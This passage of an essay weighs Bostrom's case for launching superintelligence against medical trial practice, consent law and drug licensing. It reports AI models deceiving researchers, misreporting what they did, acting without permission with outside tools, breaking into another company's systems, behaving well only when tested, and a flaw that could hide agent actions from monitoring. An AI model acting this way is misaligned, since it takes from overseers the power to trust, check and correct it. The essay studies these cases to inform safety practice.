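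Ageing also differs from a malformation in a way that helps Bostrom's argument, since everyone ages, while someone with a malformation may live to ninety without a bleed. But the patients whom Mohr and colleagues left untreated could still choose treatment later if their malformation bled or a safer method appeared. Intervening early had seemed sensible for malformations too, since a burst one can kill and removing it prevents that. Only a comparison with untreated patients showed how much harm the treatments were doing.

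### Other routes to a longer life

A doctor has to tell a patient about the alternatives before an operation. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They say they would regard it as a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want to wait until somebody knows how to do it safely. The alternatives they recommend in the meantime are ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI built for medicine, and brain preservation.

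Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed. They reply that an unsafe one would kill those same people and everyone else. They compare the gamble to jumping off a cliff because living at high altitude is uncomfortable, when one could look for another way down the mountain.

The case for seeking other treatments for ageing depends on how dangerous it would be to launch superintelligence. If the risk of catastrophe is 99 per cent, a launch gives the average person 14 expected years of life under Bostrom's assumptions, so even ageing normally is better. If the risk is 20 per cent, a launch gives 1,120 years, and an alternative would have to be extremely promising to compete. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is close to 99 per cent. They name gene therapy and cancer vaccines as promising, but don't estimate how soon such work could slow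 ageing or how many people now alive would benefit.

Laboratory evidence gives some reason for hope. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when they started taking it late in life. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. Nobody has shown a similar effect in people. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. Bostrom also calls progress in longevity medicine slow, though he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

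Narrow AI, such as Google DeepMind's protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, does one kind of task and does not pursue its own aims across the world. One commenter argued to Bostrom that such tools could bring very ambitious benefits, and that tools which improved human judgement would also make reckless gambles less likely. Bostrom doubts that they would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments would need trials and worldwide distribution. But the same obstacles could delay treatments that superintelligence invented, yet his models assume that the death rate drops as soon as a launch succeeds.

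Another alternative is brain preservation, in which technicians would use chemicals or extreme cold to stop a brain from decaying after death, in the hope that later medicine could revive the person. Nobody has ever revived a person preserved this way. Bostrom thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that present methods preserve enough for revival, but notes that hardly anyone signs up and that people dislike the thought of leaving their own time and companions.

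A commenter on the same post observed that Bostrom's argument becomes a good argument for preservation if one replaces the chance of catastrophe with the chance that preservation fails. Someone who would accept a 90 per cent risk of death for a 10 per cent chance of a very long life should welcome a procedure with a 10 per cent chance of working. A failed preservation harms nobody else, and the patient was already dead. However, reviving anyone would probably require medicine far beyond today's, so preservation is more a way of waiting for superintelligence than of doing without it.

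### How much the alternatives change the date

Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatment could push the best launch date back considerably, even before the treatment exists, if people were confident it was coming. In his example, everyone becomes sure that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, when the risk is minimal. Fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at today's rate, because five years at the full rate and 45 years at a tenth of it equal 9.5 years at the full rate.

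The next table applies Bostrom's waiting formula to several alternatives. As in the earlier example, the catastrophe probability starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year. The changes in medicine take effect immediately, and preserved people can be revived only if the launch succeeds. Bostrom does not give these figures.

| During the wait | Best delay | Risk at launch |
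|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent of people die each year | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Medicine halves that death rate | 19 years | 18% |
| Medicine cuts it by 90 per cent | 53 years | 3% |
| All the dead are preserved, and a tenth are revivable | 11 years | 29% |
| All the dead are preserved, and half are revivable | 25 years | 14% |

A small chance of revival changes little, but a large fall in the death rate turns a gamble of about one in three into one of about one in thirty. The best date therefore depends heavily on how likely such a fall is. One commenter complained that Bostrom barely examines this question. The commenter wrote that Bostrom models several speeds of safety progress in detail but treats other routes to long life as a side calculation, so he in effect gives them almost no chance in his main tables.

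A defender of the paper replied that it has a section on this subject. The commenter answered that the section covers what would happen if death rates fell, but not how likely that is over the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom pointed to his remarks about slow progress in longevity medicine and apologised that they included no numbers. The commenter is right that this leaves a gap, because under the same model, someone who expected medicine to halve death rates soon would wait more than twice as long.

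Other treatments are a much better argument for delaying superintelligence than for giving it up. Suppose there were an even chance that researchers would find an equally good cure for ageing in 30 years without superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, about half of today's people would die before then, and the break-even risk for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97 per cent to about 74 per cent.

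### Whether earlier generations could have made the same argument

People in every earlier generation were also going to die, and a critic on LessWrong asked Bostrom's readers to imagine applying his analysis to any of them. The critic argued that people would have gambled everything on extremely slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

One reply is that no earlier generation had a plausible cure for ageing. Today's biologists understand a good deal about how cells age and have lengthened the lives of laboratory animals, so a cure is a more reasonable hope now. This answers the simplest version of the objection, in which mortality alone justifies the gamble.

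But the calculation can favour a gamble even when a cure is unlikely. Suppose that an alchemist had offered a procedure that might kill everyone. If it didn't, it had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving everyone 1,400 years to live, and would otherwise change nothing. For people with 40 years left, it would have raised life expectancy at any risk of extinction up to about 3.3 per cent. If 40 successive generations had correctly followed the rule and each taken such a gamble at a 3 per cent risk, stopping only if one succeeded, there would have been about a 69 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of finding the cure.

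Earlier people also sometimes believed that they had a cure. Historians think that several emperors of China's Tang dynasty died from elixirs of immortality that contained mercury or other poisons. Their physicians had theories and texts to support the treatment, and the emperors would eventually have died without it. The deaths were mostly limited to people who drank the elixirs, so others could learn from the result. The reply to the critic therefore needs better evidence that this cure would work than the emperors had for theirs. "What must be known before a dangerous treatment is given" examines how much of that evidence exists.

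## What must be known before a dangerous treatment is given

The Tang physicians had no comparison group of similar men who went without the elixir, so they could always blame a death on something else. Bostrom's second premise, that superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve people's lives if it went well, requires an estimate of the benefit, and his formulas also require an estimate of the danger. Medicine estimates a treatment's benefits and dangers by testing it on people in stages.

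### How a trial produces its figures

In phase 1 cancer trials, doctors usually raise the dose after every three patients. If one of the three has a severe side effect, three more get the same dose. Once two patients at the same dose have severe side effects, the doctors stop raising it and return to the previous dose.

Animal tests can't replace this caution. In 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London injected six healthy men, minutes apart, with an antibody called TGN1412, at a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. If the researchers had waited a few hours after the first injection, the other five men would probably have avoided harm.

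Dose escalation shows how much of a drug people can tolerate, but not whether they live longer with it. To find that out, researchers assign patients at random to the new treatment or the usual one. The groups then differ only by chance in age, fitness and other traits, including those nobody measured.

Researchers who repeatedly check a trial's results may stop it when chance has produced an apparent effect. If they test a worthless drug and check five times for a difference that chance alone would produce 5 per cent of the time, they will find one in about 14 per cent of such trials. Stopping rules correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. Under a rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the first of five checks must show a difference that chance would produce about five times in a million. The last check requires only slightly stronger evidence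 than a single test would.

In large trials, an independent monitoring board sees the deaths in each group as they accumulate, while the investigators usually do not. The board can recommend ending the trial early, and it often needs less evidence to do so for harm than for benefit.

### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

In the 1980s, many oncologists believed that much larger doses of chemotherapy could cure breast cancers that ordinary doses could not. Such doses would also destroy the patient's bone marrow, so doctors collected some of her marrow or blood stem cells before giving the drugs and returned them afterward to rebuild her blood.

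In 1993, William Peters and colleagues reported on 85 women whose cancer had spread to ten or more lymph nodes. After two and a half years, about 72 per cent were alive without a relapse, compared with 38 to 52 per cent of women in earlier trials of ordinary chemotherapy. The treatment killed about 12 per cent of the women, but the 72 per cent figure already accounted for those deaths. A patient who trusted the comparison had good reason to accept the risk.

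That same year, a California jury ordered the insurer Health Net to pay $89 million for refusing to cover the treatment for Nelene Fox, who had since died. Other insurers began to cover it, and some states required them to. By various estimates, about 23,000 to 40,000 American women had the treatment in the 1990s. Because women could get it from their own hospitals, they had little reason to join a trial that might randomly assign them to the standard drugs, and the trials took most of the decade to fill.

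In May 1999, researchers presented the results of five trials at the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Four showed no clear survival benefit, but the fifth, by Werner Bezwoda of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, showed a large one. An American team visited him in early 2000, before starting a bigger trial of his regimen. They found no signed consent forms and no record that the ethics committee had approved the study. The patient records they saw did not match what he had presented. Bezwoda admitted that he had misreported the treatment he gave the comparison group, and the university dismissed him.

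Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues ran one of the other trials, in 199 women whose cancer had spread to distant organs and had responded to initial chemotherapy. Three years later, 32 per cent of the high-dose group were alive, compared with 38 per cent of the women on ordinary doses, a difference that could be due to chance. Peters also ran a randomised trial, in 785 women with many affected lymph nodes. He reported in 2005 that the high-dose group had fewer relapses, but that the high-dose treatment had killed 33 women and the lower dose none. After five years, 71 per cent of each group were alive.

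Peters's first patients had probably done well partly because doctors chose women who were fit enough for the treatment and used extra scans to rule out those whose cancer had already spread further. In 1997, Zia Rahman and colleagues examined the effect of such selection among women with advanced breast cancer who had all received ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for high doses lived for a median of about 30 months, and the rest for 17.

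### The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors assumed the drugs would save lives, and some thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. The researchers first tried the drugs on every patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so everyone in the comparison seemed to be responding. The original plan tested only for a benefit, but the monitoring board added a limit for harm. In April 1989, the board recommended stopping both drugs. Two years later, Debra Echt and colleagues published the full count, which covered an average of ten months of follow-up per patient.

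| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm or cardiac arrest | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not.

Doctors had been prescribing these drugs without noticing the harm, because sudden death was already expected in patients with a recent heart attack. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that most of the deaths on the drugs were avoidable. The doctors had also relied on the wrong measure. They treated a steadier heartbeat as a sign that patients would survive, much as people treat good behaviour in a laboratory test as a sign of what an AI system will do after launch.

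### Evidence that AI could deliver the cure

Some drugs that AI helped to design have gone through human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while the 17 on placebo had lost 20 millilitres. These groups are very small, the trial's main purpose was to check safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems.

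In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with a combination of physics simulations and machine learning, had met its goals in two large trials. But in May 2025, Recursion, a company that relies on AI, dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered molecules had passed each phase of clinical trials. Between 80 and 90 per cent had passed phase 1, a higher share than usual. About 40 per cent had passed phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works. That is similar to the share for other drugs, though few AI-discovered molecules had got that far. AI may therefore have helped chemists make better molecules, but not yet helped them predict which ones would make patients well.

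The evidence on ageing comes from a much earlier stage of research. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. Cells treated with the new versions showed more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells treated with the originals. The cells were in dishes, and nobody knows whether the method would lengthen a human life.

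AI has advanced faster in mathematics. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. Groups that maintain proof-checking software said they had verified it. Such a result makes it easier to believe that a far more capable system could solve the biology of ageing, but a drug, unlike a proof, can't be verified by software alone and has to be tested in people over time.

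A one-year trial could detect a cure as effective as the one Bostrom imagines. Roughly 200 of every 10,000 seventy-year-olds in a rich country die each year, but only seven would die at the rate he assumes after an AI launch. The trial wouldn't show whether the effect would last for centuries. It could take place before most people used the cure, but only after the launch that produced it.

Bostrom infers the benefit from the very low death rate of young adults. Their death rate shows that human biology allows one that low, and a system far better than every human scientist would probably find out how to restore it. This argument is reasonable, but so was the argument for high-dose chemotherapy. The next table drops his assumption that everyone who survives the launch is cured. It assumes that if the launch kills nobody, there is some chance that life expectancy rises to 1,400 years, and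 otherwise it stays at 40.

| Chance that the cure works | Break-even risk | Break-even risk, 3% yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Someone who weighs all years equally can seriously doubt the cure and still accept a large risk, because the possible gain of 1,400 years is so large. Doubt matters much more to someone who discounts the future. If the chance of a cure is 10 per cent, their tolerable risk falls from 44 to 7 per cent.

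### Where catastrophe probabilities come from

The heart-failure trial's figure of 3.6 per cent for early deaths came from counting about 22 deaths among 610 patients. Nobody can measure the risk of launching a superintelligence this way, because one failure would kill everyone. Even a successful launch would reveal little about the risk. After n launches without a disaster, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk per launch was below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 95 per cent after one launch and does not fall below 10 per cent until 29 launches in a row have succeeded.

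The published figures are judgements, and some forecasters reach theirs by breaking the question into steps. In 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave 65 per cent to people being able to build sufficiently capable systems by then, 80 per cent to there being strong incentives to do so, and 40 per cent to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. He then gave 65 per cent to such systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40 per cent to this growing until humanity permanently lost control, and 95 per cent to that loss being a catastrophe. Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent.

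Small disagreements at each step make a large difference to the product. Raising each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by ten percentage points, capped at 100, gives a product of 13 per cent, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6 per cent. He later raised his estimate to over 10 per cent.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

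The answer depends even more on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues organised, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both medians are far below Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of about 99 per cent.

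A 2025 survey by Severin Field suggests one reason for the disagreement. Only 21 per cent of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or it may be that only worried people look them up.

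Bostrom can reply that a probability doesn't have to be a frequency. A surgeon trying a new operation also has to act on a best guess, and the go/no-go rule doesn't need a precise estimate. If the threshold is 97 per cent, someone unsure whether the risk is 1 or 50 per cent gets the same answer. But the launch threshold in the waiting model depends heavily on how fast safety work lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that.

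### Bostrom's model of safety tests

Bostrom models this ignorance separately. When the system first exists, its probability of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk at that moment.

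By the time of the first test, the seven possible risks have fallen to between 0.8 and 79 per cent, with an average of 40. A pass lowers the average risk to about 24 per cent, and a fail raises it to about 64. A single result can therefore help considerably to distinguish very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones.

The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, as Bostrom acknowledges. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten. An evaluator who initially thought the two risks equally likely would need to see 26 passes in a row before the lower risk became 20 times as likely as the higher, even if the risk stayed the same throughout. Bostrom's schedule implies only four or five tests in the first six years, including one after about ten weeks and another after seven months.

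The best policy in this model is to let test results determine the launch date rather than fixing it in advance. Like a trial's monitoring board, the planner goes ahead soon if the early tests go well and keeps working if they don't. If the starting risk is not high, the launch usually comes within a year or two. Testing adds only a little expected value over the best fixed pause, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

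His tests may also be more reliable than real ones. In the model, a system with an 80 per cent risk fails four tests in five. A real system that could recognise a test might behave well during it and fail only after launch, so we would learn little about the danger from any number of passes. The patients in CAST had also all passed a test, since the drugs had steadied their heartbeats.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

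In 2026 OpenAI began to take some of the steps supported by Bostrom's model and used in medical trials, though no company has announced a launch of superintelligence. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for certain results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour on smaller ones. This is close to dose escalation and has the same weakness. As the TGN1412 trial showed, a smaller dose or a different subject may not reveal what the full treatment will do.

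In September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests and had tried to deceive researchers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further.

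The tests therefore changed a decision, as Bostrom says they must. But Exame reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Fixing a system and testing it again is fine, but it creates the same problem as checking a trial too often. In Bostrom's model, a system whose risk stayed at 50 per cent would pass at least one of five tests 97 per cent of the time. A company that acted on the latest pass alone would ignore the earlier failures, which Bostrom's planner takes into account.

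OpenAI also wants developers to prepare safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in other dangerous industries have used them for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same week that the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, says that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

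The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Under the guidelines, researchers should also watch for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. OpenAI said it was still putting these measures into practice.

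These rules resemble a trial's stopping rules. They specify what to do when something goes visibly wrong, but not how low the risk of catastrophe must be. OpenAI's September pause shows the limits of that approach. The company had stopped training its most capable models because one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it restarted on 1 October, after AI agents had attacked its defences and it had fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

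By late November, according to Exame, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were telling the news site Axios that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. If they are right, the risk may sometimes rise as the work continues, whereas it only falls in all of Bostrom's models.

### Licensing AI like a drug

In 1962, the United States began requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. Several people have proposed a similar regulator for AI. The lawyer Andrew Tutt called for "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 article. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable systems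 and be able to revoke their licences.

Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop worked out a fuller version for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Under their plan, the developer would have to show that a system was safe, and regulators would check it at several points during development and keep monitoring it after release. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

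Existing law requires less. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules its safety practices must meet. These require or encourage developers to document how they manage severe risks, but they don't require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

One objection is that a drug has a stated dose and use, while a general-purpose AI system has neither. A regulator could instead license levels of capability, roughly as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed on 30 November. Developers would show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each threshold. The company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες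 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

A licence required only for sale could also come too late to prevent harm. A drug harms nobody in storage, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal work, before any customer had used the models involved. A licensing agency would therefore have to approve training and internal use as well, which would mean supervising research every day.

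The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling, so that more people could do it without a licence, while the rules protected the largest companies from competition. This objection is strong for today's ordinary models but weaker for the first superintelligence if building it takes an enormous data centre, which would be hard to hide.

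Delay also does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines without making them noticeably better, and Bostrom makes a similar complaint about delaying superintelligence. In his model, if a launch carried a 20 per cent risk, a two-year review would have to lower it to about 16 per cent to be worth the delay, or to about 19 per cent if people died at today's actual rate. The review could do that by making the developer fix something or by stopping the worst systems, but if it only added paperwork, more people would die because of the delay.

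### The surgeon who profits from operating

A surgeon paid for each operation has a financial reason to conclude that patients need one. In 2013, the economist Jean Mitchell compared groups of American urologists who had bought their own radiation equipment with groups who had not. In the groups that bought it, the share of prostate cancer patients treated with such equipment rose from 13 to 32 per cent after the purchase, compared with a rise from 14 to 16 per cent in the other groups. The owners may have believed in the treatment, as people at hospitals that earned money from high-dose chemotherapy probably did.

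AI developers have stronger incentives of the same kind. A developer builds the system, runs most of the tests, decides whether the results are good enough and earns the money if it launches. In the Hugging Face case, California's attorney general has accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of having an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and OpenAI did delay products and training. But News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. This is like a surgeon saying he'd like to postpone an operation but might lose the patient to another surgeon.

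Unlike a surgeon, AI developers would face the danger themselves, which gives them an added reason for care. This helps only if they judge the risk correctly, and people who have spent years on a project tend to underrate its dangers. A developer may also accept a risk it would otherwise refuse if it expects a less careful rival to launch anyway.

Medicine has checks on the surgeon's judgement. An ethics committee has to approve a trial before it starts, a monitoring board can recommend stopping it, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. These checks aren't fully independent, since companies pay for most drug trials and choose the board's members, but a company can't approve its own drug.

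OpenAI still makes the final decision about its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and the company's own bodies review a model before it moves to the next stage. The leaders who can veto training are its research, safety and science chiefs. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some internal models, data and staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which would judge the companies that founded it.

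The outside evaluators can publish their findings, within limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The Americans who exposed Bezwoda went to his hospital and read the patients' files, and other hospitals then stopped using his results to justify the treatment.

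## Whose consent would be needed

The American doctors who visited Werner Bezwoda found no signed consent forms among his records. Even if his chemotherapy had worked as well as he claimed, he would have wronged any woman he treated without her permission. Good evidence that a treatment works is a reason to offer it, but someone still has to accept it. The fourth premise of the argument about superintelligence omits this step between what one patient may accept and what is acceptable for humanity.

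### The right to refuse

For consent to be valid, the patient must be able to weigh the decision, know the main risks and alternatives, and choose freely. Since 2015, when the Supreme Court ruled for Nadine Montgomery, British doctors have had to disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would think significant. Montgomery's obstetrician had not told her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, believing that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. For medical research, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011) also requires investigators to give people enough opportunity to consider taking part and to minimise coercion or undue influence.

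A competent adult may also refuse treatment for any reason or none. Lord Justice Ward called this right of veto absolute in the English Court of Appeal case *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). A surgeon who ignores it commits an assault, even if the operation saves the patient's life.

In 1993 a man with schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15 per cent, but the man refused the operation. The High Court found that he understood the choice and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent. He survived with less drastic treatment, but his refusal would have been binding even if it had led to his death.

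An amputation would have passed the break-even test easily. The test counts years of life and their quality, while a patient may care more about keeping a leg or obeying a religious rule. Even a doctor who knew exactly what a patient valued, and calculated correctly, would have a good reason to recommend the operation but no authority to perform it without the patient's consent. Similarly, someone might accept a launch because of Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent, but the threshold doesn't authorize anyone else to accept on that person's behalf.

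### Children and adults who cannot decide

Parents decide for young children, but only within limits. Ward described a 1981 case in which a baby with Down's syndrome needed surgery for a blocked intestine. She would die within days without it but could probably live 20 to 30 years if she had it. Her parents refused, and the court authorised the operation because her welfare came before their wishes.

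American research rules also limit what parents may accept. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* separates studies of minimal risk from riskier ones that might benefit the individual directly. When children take part in the riskier kind, the expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance between the two must be at least as good as the alternatives offer. Parents must give permission, and researchers normally also seek the agreement of children old enough to give it.

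About 2.4 billion people are under 18. A parent who followed these rules could consent to a launch on a child's behalf only if it was at least as good for that child as waiting. The parent would have to set aside their own shorter life expectancy and that of the child's grandparents. They would also be exposing other people's children to the risk, with no authority to decide for them.

English judges developed a principle of necessity for treating adults who can't decide for themselves. Parliament later replaced it with detailed legislation. Under Lord Goff's 1989 statement of the principle, communicating with the patient must be impracticable, and the doctor must do what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests. The principle doesn't limit how risky a treatment can be, so a surgeon may attempt a very dangerous operation on an unconscious patient if it offers the best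 chance.

Most of the adults a launch would endanger are conscious and can answer a question. Doctors can't treat a patient's ignorance as incapacity, so by analogy, these adults would keep their right to decide even if few of them understand superintelligence well. Doctors have to explain the choice in terms the patient can follow, and a patient who still finds it confusing may refuse.

### Emergency research

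Someone in cardiac arrest cannot agree to join a trial, yet doctors need trials to learn how to treat it. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* notes that the general American rules allow researchers to proceed without consent only when the risk is minimal. *Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that a moratorium had essentially shut down resuscitation research for almost four years before the government changed its rules. Strict consent requirements can therefore lead to deaths, as Bostrom would expect.

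The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) created a narrow exception to informed consent. Its conditions appear in 21 CFR 50.24, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. The patients' lives must be in danger, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The patients must be unable to consent, doctors must need to act before they could get a representative's consent, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand.

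The rule sets no numerical limit on risk, but the risk must be reasonable given the patient's condition and what is known about the standard and experimental treatments. Animal studies and other evidence must support the prospect of direct benefit to the patient. Before the trial starts, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publish the trial's risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the results. If researchers can reach a relative in time, they must ask whether the relative objects. Patients may leave the trial once they are well enough to decide.

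Between 2003 and 2006, American ambulance crews tested a blood substitute called PolyHeme under this rule. Residents who objected could wear a bracelet telling the crews to leave them out. After 30 days, 13.4 per cent of the patients assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6 per cent of those assigned to ordinary care, a difference that could be due to chance. Critics objected that hospitals kept giving PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, although they had real blood. The FDA later refused to approve PolyHeme.

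The emergency exception to consent applies only when researchers cannot ask, and AI developers know exactly who would be exposed and have time to ask them. In the worked example from Bostrom's waiting model, the best launch date for people now alive is almost nine years away. The exception therefore wouldn't cover launching superintelligence, even if an advocate argued that ageing threatens everyone's life and that no existing treatment is satisfactory. People can opt out of some emergency trials by wearing a bracelet, but nobody could opt out of the launch or withdraw afterwards. The emergency rule requires consultation, not a vote, but even to meet this lower standard, a developer would have to explain its plan in advance to everyone it might kill.

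### Fluoride, vaccines and imposed risks

Water fluoridation is closer to a launch in one respect, because officials treat a whole town at once. They add a little fluoride to the water supply to prevent tooth decay, and residents who object have to filter their water or buy it elsewhere. In the United States, local officials or voters usually decide. In England, the health secretary decides after a public consultation. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that water companies had no legal authority to add fluoride, and the practice ended there.

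American health officials recommend 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre of drinking water. The main known harm at that level is faint marks on the teeth. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre were associated with lower IQ in children, but it found too little evidence to judge the effect of 0.7. The benefit is also small. A review the same year by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, estimated that starting fluoridation today might save the average child about a quarter of a decayed tooth. Voters can also end the programme, as Utah and Florida did by law in 2025.

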